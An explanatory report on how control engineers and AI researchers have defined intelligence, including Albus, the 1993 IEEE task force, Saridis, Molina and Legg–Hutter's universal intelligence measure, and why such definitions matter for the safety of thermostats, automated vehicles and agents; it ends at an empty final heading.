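# Defining intelligence for complex dynamic systems, and why the definition matters for engineering safety

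## What are a complex dynamic system, its behaviour and its safety?

A complex dynamic system is a set of interacting parts whose condition changes over time and whose behaviour as a whole is hard to predict from the parts. Power grids, road traffic and hospitals are examples. Engineers now put machines they call intelligent into such systems, such as flight controllers that adapt to a damaged wing, self-driving road vehicles, and software agents that carry out tasks for their users. Engineers do not agree on what "intelligent" means, and a household thermostat meets only some of their definitions. The definition matters for safety because somebody has to write down what the machine must do, test whether it does it, and answer for the result when a person gets hurt. If the written requirements are vague about what "intelligent" means, the tests and the judgement of who is responsible will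 be vague too.

The vocabulary for this work comes from the older disciplines of control engineering, which aims to keep a changing system in the state people want, and safety engineering, which deals with preventing it from harming anyone.

### A thermostat and its room

A room, its heater and its thermostat form a system once somebody states the system's boundary. Whatever lies outside the boundary, such as the weather and the people who open windows, is the system's environment. The system's state is the set of quantities that, together with inputs from the environment, determines what happens next. The University of Waterloo's *What is a Dynamical System?* describes the state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number needed to specify it, and the system's history as the curve that point traces. A simple model of the room needs two numbers, the air temperature and whether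 the heater is on. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, needs four.

The thermostat's inputs are the measured temperature and the setting that the occupant has chosen. Its output is the signal that switches the heater. The heater warms the air, and the warmer air comes back to the thermostat as its next input. Engineers call this loop feedback, and they call it negative feedback when, as here, the action works against the error. In symbols:

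dT/dt = (T_out − T)/τ + h·u

Here T is the room temperature, T_out is the temperature outside, τ measures how slowly the room loses heat, h is the rate at which the heater warms the room, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C. If it is 5°C outside, τ is 10 hours and h is 4.5 degrees an hour, a room at 20°C cools at 1.5 degrees an hour with the heater off and warms at 3 degrees an hour with it on.

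So far the temperature stays inside its one-degree band, but real radiators stay hot after the switch opens. If this one gave off full heat for another ten minutes, the room would warm to about half a degree above the upper limit before cooling. The delay between the switch opening and the radiator cooling causes this overshoot.

A system is stable around some condition if it returns there, or at least stays close, after a disturbance. The room is stable in the second sense. Its temperature never settles at 20°C, but it drifts back into the same cycle after someone airs the room for five minutes. Delay can make a system unstable. The University of Waterloo demonstrates feedback by balancing a pendulum upright with corrections that arrive 0.06 seconds late. If such a delay were long enough, each push would respond to a lean the pendulum no longer had, and the pushes would amplify the swing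 instead of damping it.

Behaviour here means what an observer can record, such as the heater switching on and off and the temperature rising and falling. Control engineers have disagreed about whether this behaviour should be called "intelligent".

### What makes a system complex

The room is dynamic but hardly complex, since one equation predicts its behaviour well. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a University of York study, calls a system complex only if it has emergent behaviour, which nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Even a small system can be complex, and the study's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about how many of their neighbours are alive. A very large system has low complexity if its parts are similar and all act in familiar ways, as Engineering X's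 *Concepts and definitions in Systems* points out.

The York definition is a little too strong for its own example, the Game of Life. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting pattern can compute every later pattern, though in general only by running the rule step by step. Engineering X, an international engineering collaboration, defines complexity more modestly as the difficulty of understanding how a system will behave or of predicting what a change to it will do. This fits the example better. Under this definition, complexity is a matter of degree and depends partly on the observer.

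Several features cause the difficulty. One is nonlinearity, which means that the response is not proportional to the input. The same disturbance may have no effect one day and an enormous one another. Close to a tipping point, a small push moves the whole system into a different pattern of behaviour, as when dense but flowing motorway traffic jams without an accident or roadworks. Time lags make it hard to connect a cause with its effect. The system's boundary is also a matter of choice, which is easiest to see in a second example that recurs throughout the report.

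An automated road vehicle driving along a city street towards a pedestrian crossing must not hit anyone. Its inputs come from cameras, radar and similar sensors, its outputs are steering, braking and acceleration, and its state includes its position and speed. Delay matters more here than in the living room because, at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 7 metres in the half second its computers might take to detect a person and command the brakes. It then needs about another 14 metres to stop on a dry road.

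The boundary of this system depends on what is being assessed. An engineer checking the electronics can draw it around the sensors, computers and actuators. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) observes that someone assessing a mobility service has to include other road users, the emergency services and the road itself. This wider boundary includes a second feedback loop. A pedestrian who sees the vehicle slow down may step out, the vehicle then brakes harder, and the driver behind reacts. Over months, people who have learned that these vehicles always yield may begin to cross in front of them without looking.

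Drivers adapt as well. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes people who over-rely on partial automation and nod off at the wheel, and others who find it so annoying that they turn it off. Neither outcome shows up in a study of the vehicle or the driver alone. Yet developers often build the driving algorithms from data on human driving gathered in isolation.

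The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine unexpected interactions with tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects many others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that he was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, the addition of back-up parts. Redundancy does make a system more complicated, but designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. Similarly, a vehicle that approaches every crossing slowly has more time to correct a mistake, but its journeys take longer.

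### Open environments

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) calls an environment open when nobody can list all its features and interactions, and when new ones keep appearing, some of them after the product has gone on sale. A city street is open in both respects. For example, before electric scooters arrived, no engineer would have listed them among the things that cross the road.

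Strictly speaking, the world around the thermostat is just as unlimited, but most of it makes no difference, because the device responds to a single number and nearly everything that affects the room's temperature does so by a few physical routes. The features of an environment that matter therefore depend on the machine and its purpose. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures may matter to a vehicle that uses radar, while heat radiation may not matter unless the vehicle carries something that can sense it or be disturbed by it.

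Because of that dependence, driving many test kilometres and counting the accidents does not remove the need for the list. The count is evidence about future driving only if the test kilometres resemble future ones in the respects that matter, and to show that they do, we must first work out which respects those are.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Apart from the reference to AI, this is close to how safety engineers have long defined safety for other technology. Most of the definition's terms need some explanation.

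Safety engineers have traditionally taken harm to mean physical injury first and damage to property second, and have more recently added psychological injury and environmental damage. Habli wants AI safety to also cover discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, while keeping the specialist methods developed for physical accidents. For the vehicle at the crossing, the relevant harm is physical injury.

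*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of teaching slides on hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. A vehicle 15 metres from the crossing and travelling at 50 km/h is in a hazardous state because it can no longer stop in time. If the crossing is empty, no loss occurs. Distinguishing hazards from losses is useful because engineers have some control over the vehicle's speed but very little over who steps off the kerb.

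Habli defines risk as the product of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Both are often hard to estimate precisely, so engineers commonly grade severity in words, from a single minor injury up to multiple deaths. Civil aviation does set a numerical limit of one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. Habli considers whether a level of risk is acceptable to be a social judgement, which the people who bear the risk, or their representatives, should help make.

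The word "use" in the definition ties safety to a whole system in its context, so nobody can judge a component's safety by examining the component alone. The thermostat above lets the temperature swing by a degree or more. That is harmless in a living room, but the same device could injure a premature baby in an incubator. For the same reason, Habli finds risk especially hard to assess for general-purpose AI models, whose developers often deliberately avoid committing them to a particular purpose or context.

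### Working as designed

A system can be reliable and still be unsafe. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) rejects the assumption that reliability makes a system safe, which it calls one of the most pervasive in engineering. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

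An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen with a vehicle. In March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings Burton and colleagues retell, the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the label changed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was unavoidable, but it did not brake because its designers had made it suppress braking in that situation. They wanted to avoid sudden stops for objects that were not there, and they assumed that an attentive human operator would take over, but the operator was looking at her phone.

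The shifting labels were a weakness of the perception software. The missing brake command was not a malfunction, because that part of the system did what its designers had specified. Making it more reliable would not have made it brake. The car industry has separate standards for the two kinds of problem, and *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) discusses both. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the intended function is itself inadequate or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

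### Stating what is required, and checking it

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for someone to judge whether a system meets it. "Keep the sensor reading between 19°C and 21°C whenever it is above −10°C outside" is a specification for the heating. Verification shows that the system meets the specification, which for the heating takes only a thermometer and a week of cold weather. Validation shows that the specification matches what people needed. If the sensor hangs above the radiator, it may read a steady 20°C while the bed by the window stays at 16°C, and the heating will pass verification but fail validation.

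The Mars Polar Lander was lost in much the same way. Leveson recounts that its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut down the engines, as its requirements specified, and the spacecraft fell to the surface.

Poddey and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why validation is harder than verification. If an all-knowing observer could sort every possible combination of purpose, machine and environment into valid and invalid, engineers could check their design against that list, and validation would reduce to verification. No such list exists for an open environment. The written specification includes only those expectations of the machine that somebody thought to express, and safety researchers call this shortfall the semantic gap.

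Restricting where the machine may operate is one way to make the task smaller. The operational design domain of an automated vehicle states the conditions in which it is meant to work, including the types of road, weather, speeds and users. A rough example is "German motorways in daylight". The restriction helps, but the environment remains open. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) notes that a vehicle still has to cope with careless road users and with failures among its own many components. It may also meet unexpected traffic rules. Some British motorways, for example, close a lane by showing a red X above it, and drivers must then move to another lane. The regulations for automated lane-keeping that Burton and colleagues examined in 2021 did not mention these signs or require a vehicle to be able to change lanes.

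Developers bring the results together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim might be "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these streets in daylight". Narrower claims about detection, braking and maintenance support it, each with its own tests or analyses. Habli values safety cases because they make the reasoning explicit, so others can question whether the evidence is sufficient and the assumptions hold.

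All of this assumes that someone has decided what the vehicle should do. Suppose a man stands at the kerb beside the crossing, looking at his phone. The vehicle could stop and wait for him, perhaps for a long time while traffic builds up behind. It could also creep forward, or carry on at a reduced speed. Most people could say which they would want if they saw the street, but no one can go through every such scene beforehand, so engineers write the requirement in general terms, such as "the vehicle shall respond appropriately to pedestrians". Two competent testers could watch the same recording and disagree about whether it did. Engineers have to define appropriate behaviour at that kerb before anyone can check whether the vehicle behaved that way.

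## How have control engineers defined an intelligent system?

*Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) defines intelligence as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment", a definition that engineers have cited since the early 1990s. Two testers could disagree about whether an action is appropriate. Albus calls an action appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and defines success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal.

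James Albus worked on robots at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He wanted a single definition of intelligence for machines and living things, covering everything from the thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build, and from the insect to Einstein. He thought behaviour could be intelligent even if people understood it. For example, he considered a robot that spot-welds car bodies intelligent, even though its engineers know how it works.

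### Albus's definition, clause by clause

To act at all, a system must sense its environment, make decisions and control what it does. Albus treats these abilities as the minimum for intelligence, and a thermostat has all three.

The thermostat's environment is uncertain because the device cannot predict when somebody will open a window. Albus does not state how much uncertainty he requires, so even this small amount is enough. Rzevski (1995), in *Artificial intelligence in engineering*, also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, but he puts thermostats and autopilots in a separate class, which he calls "proto-intelligent". Their designers knew beforehand which quantities would change, within what range, and how the machine should respond. Only the timing and size of the changes were unknown. For Rzevski, intelligent behaviour begins where designers cannot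 choose a response to every combination of events in advance, as when a mobile robot has to tell a person from a piece of furniture.

Since Albus refers to the probability of success, an appropriate action can still fail. If a vehicle brakes for a pedestrian but slides on ice that its sensors could not detect, it has still acted appropriately. However, Albus does not specify the baseline from which the probability must increase. Suppose the vehicle would pass the man with the phone safely 99% of the time at full speed, 99.9% of the time at a reduced speed, and 99.99% of the time if it stopped first. Slowing down and stopping both increase the probability of success compared with full speed, so both are appropriate. An engineer who wants the vehicle to take the best available action needs a stricter definition.

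The vehicle's ultimate goal might be to bring its passenger to the station without hurting anyone, and getting past the crossing would be one of its subgoals. Subgoals are useful to a tester, who can see within seconds whether the vehicle has achieved one. But achieving a subgoal counts as success only if it supports the ultimate goal. A vehicle that clears the crossing by driving at people until they jump back has achieved its subgoal but put the ultimate goal at risk.

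Albus places the ultimate goal and the criteria of success outside the system. Designers, programmers and operators set them for a machine. For an animal, the ultimate goal is to propagate its genes, and natural selection sets the criteria. His definition therefore does not determine what the vehicle should do about the man at the kerb, and engineers who call the vehicle intelligent in Albus's sense still have to write the criterion for success. Driving past the man at a reduced speed may be appropriate if the operator's criterion includes only collisions and journey time, but may be inappropriate if it also includes frightening people.

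He thinks of intelligence as a matter of degree, which depends on computing power, the sophistication of the algorithms, and the information and values stored in memory. Learning can make a system more intelligent, but a system can be intelligent without learning, since many animals act well on instinct alone.

### Four elements and seven levels

Albus also proposed an internal design for such a system, with four elements. Sensory processing compares sensor signals with what the system expected and picks out objects and events. The world model is the system's best estimate of the state of the world, and it can also simulate what might happen next. Value judgment works out the costs, risks and benefits of the present situation and of possible plans. Behaviour generation selects goals, makes plans and carries them out.

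At the crossing, these elements would work in a loop. Behaviour generation proposes several plans, such as stopping, creeping forward or carrying on. The world model predicts the result of each, including whether the man is likely to step out. Value judgment scores these results, and behaviour generation carries out the best-scoring plan. If the designers penalised delay heavily and near misses lightly, the vehicle may carry on even when it correctly predicts that the man is likely to step out.

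The thermostat fits this scheme only loosely, because its world model is a single temperature reading. Rzevski doubts that a world model is necessary. He mentions robots that link perception directly to action, based on the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

In Albus's design, the four elements appear at every level of a hierarchy. His example has seven levels, with time scales from three milliseconds to one day. The lowest level sends commands to individual motors, the middle levels find paths around obstacles and coordinate simple tasks, and the top level makes long-range plans. At each higher level, the control loop runs about ten times more slowly, perception becomes about ten times coarser, and plans reach about ten times further.

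One reason for the factor of ten is that nested control loops tend to become unstable unless their speeds differ by about that much. The other is that planning further ahead takes exponentially more computation. With two options at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps, but 2^1000 sequences of a thousand steps, which no computer could search. Three layers of ten-step plans can cover the same thousand steps without any layer planning more than ten of its own steps ahead.

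The hierarchy also determines how the system reacts to surprises. In every control cycle, each level checks whether its current subtask is working. If the subtask fails, that level switches at once to an emergency action prepared in advance, while its planner works out a new plan. For the vehicle, the emergency action might be to brake in its lane.

### The task force of 1993

In May 1993, the Control Systems Society of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, set up a task force to define "intelligent control." Panos Antsaklis of the University of Notre Dame led it, and Albus was one of its thirteen members. Their report, *Defining Intelligent Control* (1993), notes that many people had come to equate the term with neural networks and fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic works with categories, such as "fairly warm," that can apply to a degree.

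The task force distinguished intelligent control by the problems it addresses. Conventional control deals mainly with processes described by differential equations, such as the speed of the rollers in a steel mill. Intelligent control might also include diagnosing faults in the mill and choosing roller speeds based on the orders, the maintenance schedule and the available machines.

The task force declined to define intelligence in general. Psychologists, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers had not reached a consensus, and the controversy over IQ tests suggested that one was far off. The task force needed only a way to distinguish intelligent control systems from conventional ones. It accepted early on that different problems might need different definitions.

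Its report begins with a general characterisation that repeats Albus's definition almost word for word. The members acknowledged that this might make even a thermostat intelligent, at a low level, but observed that people usually reserve the word for highly intelligent systems. They therefore listed four alternatives, labelled A to D, for such systems.

Alternative A defines machine intelligence as the process of analysing data, organising it and converting it into knowledge. Knowledge here means structured information that removes uncertainty about a specific task. This definition leads to a principle of George Saridis, another member, which the next subsection explains.

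Under alternative B, a control system is intelligent if it organises its own controller according to an internal principle. Michael Lemmon defends this view in the same report. If a designer labels a range of temperatures "TOO HOT" and programs the controller to cool the system in that range, Lemmon attributes the intelligence to the designer. The controller does not understand what the label is for, and if conditions change it may go on issuing commands that no longer make sense. A thermostat does this if somebody moves its sensor above the radiator. Lemmon concludes that engineers cannot always tell whether a system is intelligent by watching it, and that they have to test whether it revises its own labels. Albus does not object to a system relying on knowledge supplied by its designer. He thinks that success at complex tasks usually depends more on stored knowledge of how to do them than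 on sophisticated planning.

Alternative C identifies intelligence by three procedures: focusing attention, searching through combinations, and generalising. Applying them repeatedly produces several levels of detail. A system with only one level, such as a thermostat, has rudimentary intelligence. Alex Meystel, who uses the same procedures in his contribution, grades systems by what they can do. Systems in the lowest grade only correct errors. Those in the second grade also plan, using options their designers supplied. Systems in the third grade create new options, and those in the highest grade reformulate their assignment when the situation changes.

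Alternative D describes a system designed to achieve a high-level goal autonomously even though its goals, models or control laws are not completely defined. These may have been unknown to the designers or may have changed unexpectedly.

The task force's working definition had three requirements. An intelligent system must be highly adaptable to significant unanticipated changes, "and so learning is essential". It must be highly autonomous in dealing with change. It must also cope with significant complexity, which leads to structures such as hierarchies.

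### Precision and intelligence

Saridis's principle of increasing precision with decreasing intelligence describes how to distribute work inside a machine. *Analytical design of intelligent machines* (Saridis and Valavanis, 1988) applies the principle to machines that must work in uncertain environments with little supervision, and arranges such a machine in three levels, with intelligence highest at the top and precision highest at the bottom.

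In *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, Saridis gives the example of a robot for construction work in space. Its organisation level makes an abstract plan with minimal knowledge of the robot's current surroundings. At the coordination level, a dispatcher interprets the plan and assigns tasks to separate coordinators for vision, motion and grasping. The execution level contains the cameras, motors and other hardware. Similarly, the part of the automated vehicle that chooses a route does not need to know the position of the kerb to the centimetre, while the part that controls the brakes has to apply the right pressure but does not choose the route.

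To compare the levels, Saridis uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 0.69. If experience raises the probability of one to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.33. The organisation level selects the sequence of actions with the lowest entropy, and feedback from successful attempts then updates the probabilities. At the execution level, entropy measures the complexity of the work, and Saridis takes precision to be proportional to complexity. In another paper, Saridis and Valavanis (1988) treat the whole control problem as minimising the total entropy. They also state the principle the other way round, as decreasing precision with increasing intelligence.

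*A Boltzmann machine for the organization of intelligent machines* reports that Saridis defined the principle intuitively in 1979 and derived it mathematically in 1988, and compares it to the structure of management in an organisation. The comparison is apt, since a director decides what a factory should make and a machinist works to a tolerance. But an engineer cannot use the principle to determine whether a given machine is intelligent, because it describes how to arrange the parts of a machine already assumed to be intelligent.

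Like Saridis, Albus makes the higher levels coarser than the lower ones. However, he repeats the same four elements at every level, while Saridis gives each level its own kind of machinery and puts little intelligence at the lowest level.

### Where the definitions disagree

The task force's working definition requires learning, while Albus's does not. The argument for requiring it is that designers can prepare responses only to changes they expect, so the machine has to learn the others for itself. This is plausible for lasting changes, such as a new kind of vehicle on the roads, but less convincing for a fallen tree. A vehicle can plan a new route around the tree and retain nothing afterward, so it adapts without learning. The task force acknowledges that adaptation does not necessarily require learning, but considers learning essential for adapting to a wide variety of unexpected changes.

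The thermostat has some intelligence under Albus's definition and under alternative C, but it does not meet the working definition. Hendler (2013), in *Intelligent Systems, Introduction to*, regards this kind of problem as typical of the field. Defining "robot" as anything that acts autonomously would include a thermostat, but a tighter definition would exclude remotely operated machines, which clearly use related technology.

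Autonomy causes a more serious difficulty. The working definition makes it part of intelligence, but Antsaklis, in his own contribution to the report, calls autonomy the objective and intelligent controllers one way to achieve it. His example is the space shuttle, whose crew relied on engineers in Houston to solve unexpected problems and send instructions. Putting some of that expertise into the onboard computers would make the shuttle more autonomous.

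If intelligence is only one means to autonomy, a system can be autonomous by other means. An airport train on a fenced track can run all day without a driver because its builders have kept nearly everything unexpected off the track. It is autonomous there without being very intelligent. An engineer who included autonomy in the definition of intelligence would have trouble describing this train. Paul Werbos, also on the task force, proposed using separate words for separate concepts and calling modest improvements "smart control". He reserved true intelligent control for systems that replicate the most critical abilities of human intelligence, and wrote that no such system existed.

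The table below applies the definitions to four machines. The flight controller is adaptive in the narrow sense usual in control engineering, meaning that it re-estimates the numbers in its equations for the aircraft and adjusts its settings to match. The automated vehicle drives on city streets with software that stays fixed between updates. The language-model agent is a program that chooses and runs software tools to carry out a user's request, such as booking a trip. It is built on a model that was trained to predict text and stays fixed while the agent works. The engineers classified the thermostat under Albus's definition, Rzevski's and alternative C. The other entries come from applying the definitions' wording, and some are open to dispute.

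| Definition | Thermostat | Adaptive flight controller | Automated vehicle | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albus: acts to increase the probability of success | Yes, at a low level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rzevski: copes where designers cannot fix every response in advance | No, proto-intelligent | No, if designers foresaw the kinds of change | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative A: converts data into knowledge for a task | Hardly | Yes, about how the aircraft responds | Yes | Yes |
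| Alternative B: organises its own controller by an internal principle | No | Partly, within limits set by designers | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Alternative C: focuses attention, searches and generalises | Rudimentary | Rudimentary | Yes, if it searches among possible paths | Yes, if it compares plans |
| Alternative D: achieves a high-level goal despite incomplete definitions | No | Partly, but its goal is low-level | Yes, within its operational design domain | Yes |
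| Working definition: adapts and learns, acts autonomously, handles complexity | No | No, it adapts only to a narrow range of changes | Doubtful, it does not learn on the road | Doubtful, unless it keeps and uses notes |

Whether the vehicle meets the working definition depends on what counts as learning. Its perception software may have learned from millions of images before the vehicle reached the street. But the task force wanted learning to handle unanticipated changes, and training that ended before such a change cannot include it. Similarly, the agent may correct a mistake halfway through a booking but repeat it the next day if nothing from the first attempt remains in its memory.

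### Describing without classifying

More than thirty years after the task force, Martin Molina, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Madrid, found three criteria in use for calling a system intelligent (*What Is an Intelligent System?*, 2026). The criteria are that it uses AI methods, that it operates as an intelligent agent, or that it replicates human cognitive abilities. Molina finds none of them satisfactory as a general definition.

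Defining an intelligent system as one that uses AI methods is circular, because people call methods AI when researchers designed them to produce intelligent behaviour. The definition also ignores performance. If an engineer replaced a thermostat's switch with a neural network that turned the heater on and off at the same temperatures, the thermostat would count as intelligent, even though the room would be no more comfortable.

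For Molina, an intelligent agent observes its environment and acts rationally, selecting the actions that maximise a measure of performance, given its information and computing power. This is stricter than Albus's requirement that an action increase the probability of success, though Molina accepts that in practice engineers often settle for a sufficient score. As with Albus, the measure comes from outside the system. Each class of task has its own measure, such as travel time for a vehicle or profit for an investment adviser, so a tester can use these measures to compare two vehicles but not a vehicle with an adviser. Some researchers have tried to remove this limit with a measure of universal intelligence that covers many environments.

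Defining intelligence by comparison with human abilities is difficult because cognitive scientists disagree about which abilities to include. They also developed most of their models to explain the mind, so the models are a poor guide to building efficient machines.

Molina therefore describes intelligent systems from four points of view rather than offering a test for which systems qualify. One is the operational context, meaning how the system interacts with its user and its environment. A vehicle has to turn a passenger's general request to go to the airport into individual steering and braking commands, whereas a request to keep a room at 21°C translates almost directly into switching a heater. Another is behaviour that an observer can assess, chiefly rational action, learning, autonomy and the ability to explain results. The other two concern the system's internals, namely its basic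 functions (perceiving, assessing, deciding and executing) and its architecture, which typically combines models such as maps or neural networks with general procedures for using them.

Separating these properties is especially useful for autonomy. Molina grades autonomy on a five-level scale, from systems that only supply information to systems that carry out a whole task without the user's intervention. On this scale alone, the thermostat ranks at the top because the occupant only chooses a temperature. Molina also considers the variety of situations in which a system works well enough, which is far smaller for the thermostat than for the vehicle.

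His description doesn't determine whether the thermostat is an intelligent system. Engineers usually don't need to decide this, because they can describe what a system does instead, for example that a vehicle completes its journeys unaided on certain streets and does not learn between software updates. But a legislator writing a law on intelligent systems has to specify which products it covers.

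## Can intelligence be given as a formula and measured?

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of machines, animals and people on a single scale. Their formula adds up how well each would do in every environment that a computer could simulate. It can therefore, in principle, compare a vehicle with an investment adviser, whereas Molina's measures are specific to a class of task. Other researchers have since proposed formulas that rate the same machines quite differently.

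### The common core of seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, including Albus's. Some have little in common; one psychologist defined intelligence as abstract thinking, and another as whatever intelligence tests measure. But three features kept recurring. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

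They found the features by reading through the list and did not report how many definitions contain each one. The definition about abstract thinking mentions neither goals nor environments. They answer that abilities such as learning and understanding are implicit in the sentence, since an agent needs these abilities to succeed in many environments. This is reasonable, but it makes the sentence more a proposal about what matters in intelligence than a finding about what people mean by the word.

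Legg and Hutter's definition differs from Albus's mainly in its emphasis on breadth. Albus's definition can apply to a machine that works in a single environment, such as the robot that spot-welds car bodies. Under Legg and Hutter's, a machine that can do only one job has very little intelligence, however well it does that job.

### From a sentence to a sum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the sentence into mathematics. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples, which would suit a thermostat, gives a reward of 0 for "cold", 1 for "warm" and 0.3 for "hot". The agent has to work out its goal from the rewards, as a dog does when its owner trains it with treats.

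The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on, and E is the average over all the ways the interaction could go. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. They could instead have made each later reward count for less, but they would then have had to choose how far ahead an intelligent agent should look. If every reward counted for 5% less than the one before, for example, the agent would plan about 20 cycles ahead, which is too short for some tasks. With the cap, the balance between early and late rewards depends on the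 environment.

The scores then have to be combined. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

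They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed computer, which they call the reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. An environment's complexity is the complexity of a string that identifies it in a numbered list of all computable environments.

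An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the weighted sum of its scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that keeps rewards within the cap and is computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ cannot exceed 1.

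Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, has very low intelligence by this measure, because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring rewards would score higher, because it gains a little almost everywhere. The thermostat would presumably rank near the bottom with Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by the evidence so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because the calculation is impossible even in principle.

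Like Albus, Legg and Hutter distinguish an intelligent action from a successful one. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned the pattern and says yes, and the man shoots him, as he had planned from the start. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

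### A calculation with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist: an empty road, a junction with other traffic, and a pedestrian crossing with a man at the kerb. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Real streets would need far longer programs, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Two driving agents, A and B, score as follows.

| Environment | K | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | A, weighted | B, weighted |
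|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Junction | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Crossing | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | | 0.575 | 0.55 |

Agent A is slightly more intelligent, although B does better at both the junction and the crossing. Reversing the complexities, so that the crossing has a complexity of 1 and the empty road 3, lowers A's total to 0.3125 and raises B's to 0.6625, even though neither agent has changed.

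The complexities can change in this way because they depend on the reference machine. The program for the crossing will be short if the machine's programming language has a ready-made command for a person standing at a kerb, and longer if the language has only commands for roads and the programmer has to build the person out of simpler parts. Switching between two reference machines provably changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. In the example, a difference of two bits changed the crossing's weight by a factor of four and put B ahead. A difference of a hundred bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

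Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could alter the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. They pick any behaviour that a program can produce and describe an environment that works normally while the agent follows that behaviour, but gives no further reward once it deviates. They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, the chosen behaviour scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. The behaviour can even be "do nothing", so a vehicle that never moves could rank among the most intelligent agents. By a similar construction, AIXI can score close to zero.

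Hutter co-authored both the measure and the paper that calls it "entirely subjective". The two papers are consistent, because Leike and Hutter regard their own machines as unnatural and hope their results will help identify natural ones. However, they report that an earlier attempt to identify natural machines failed. Requiring that a short program connect the chosen machine to a standard one leaves open how to choose the standard. Until someone settles that, a difference as small as the one between A and B means very little.

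### What the average hides

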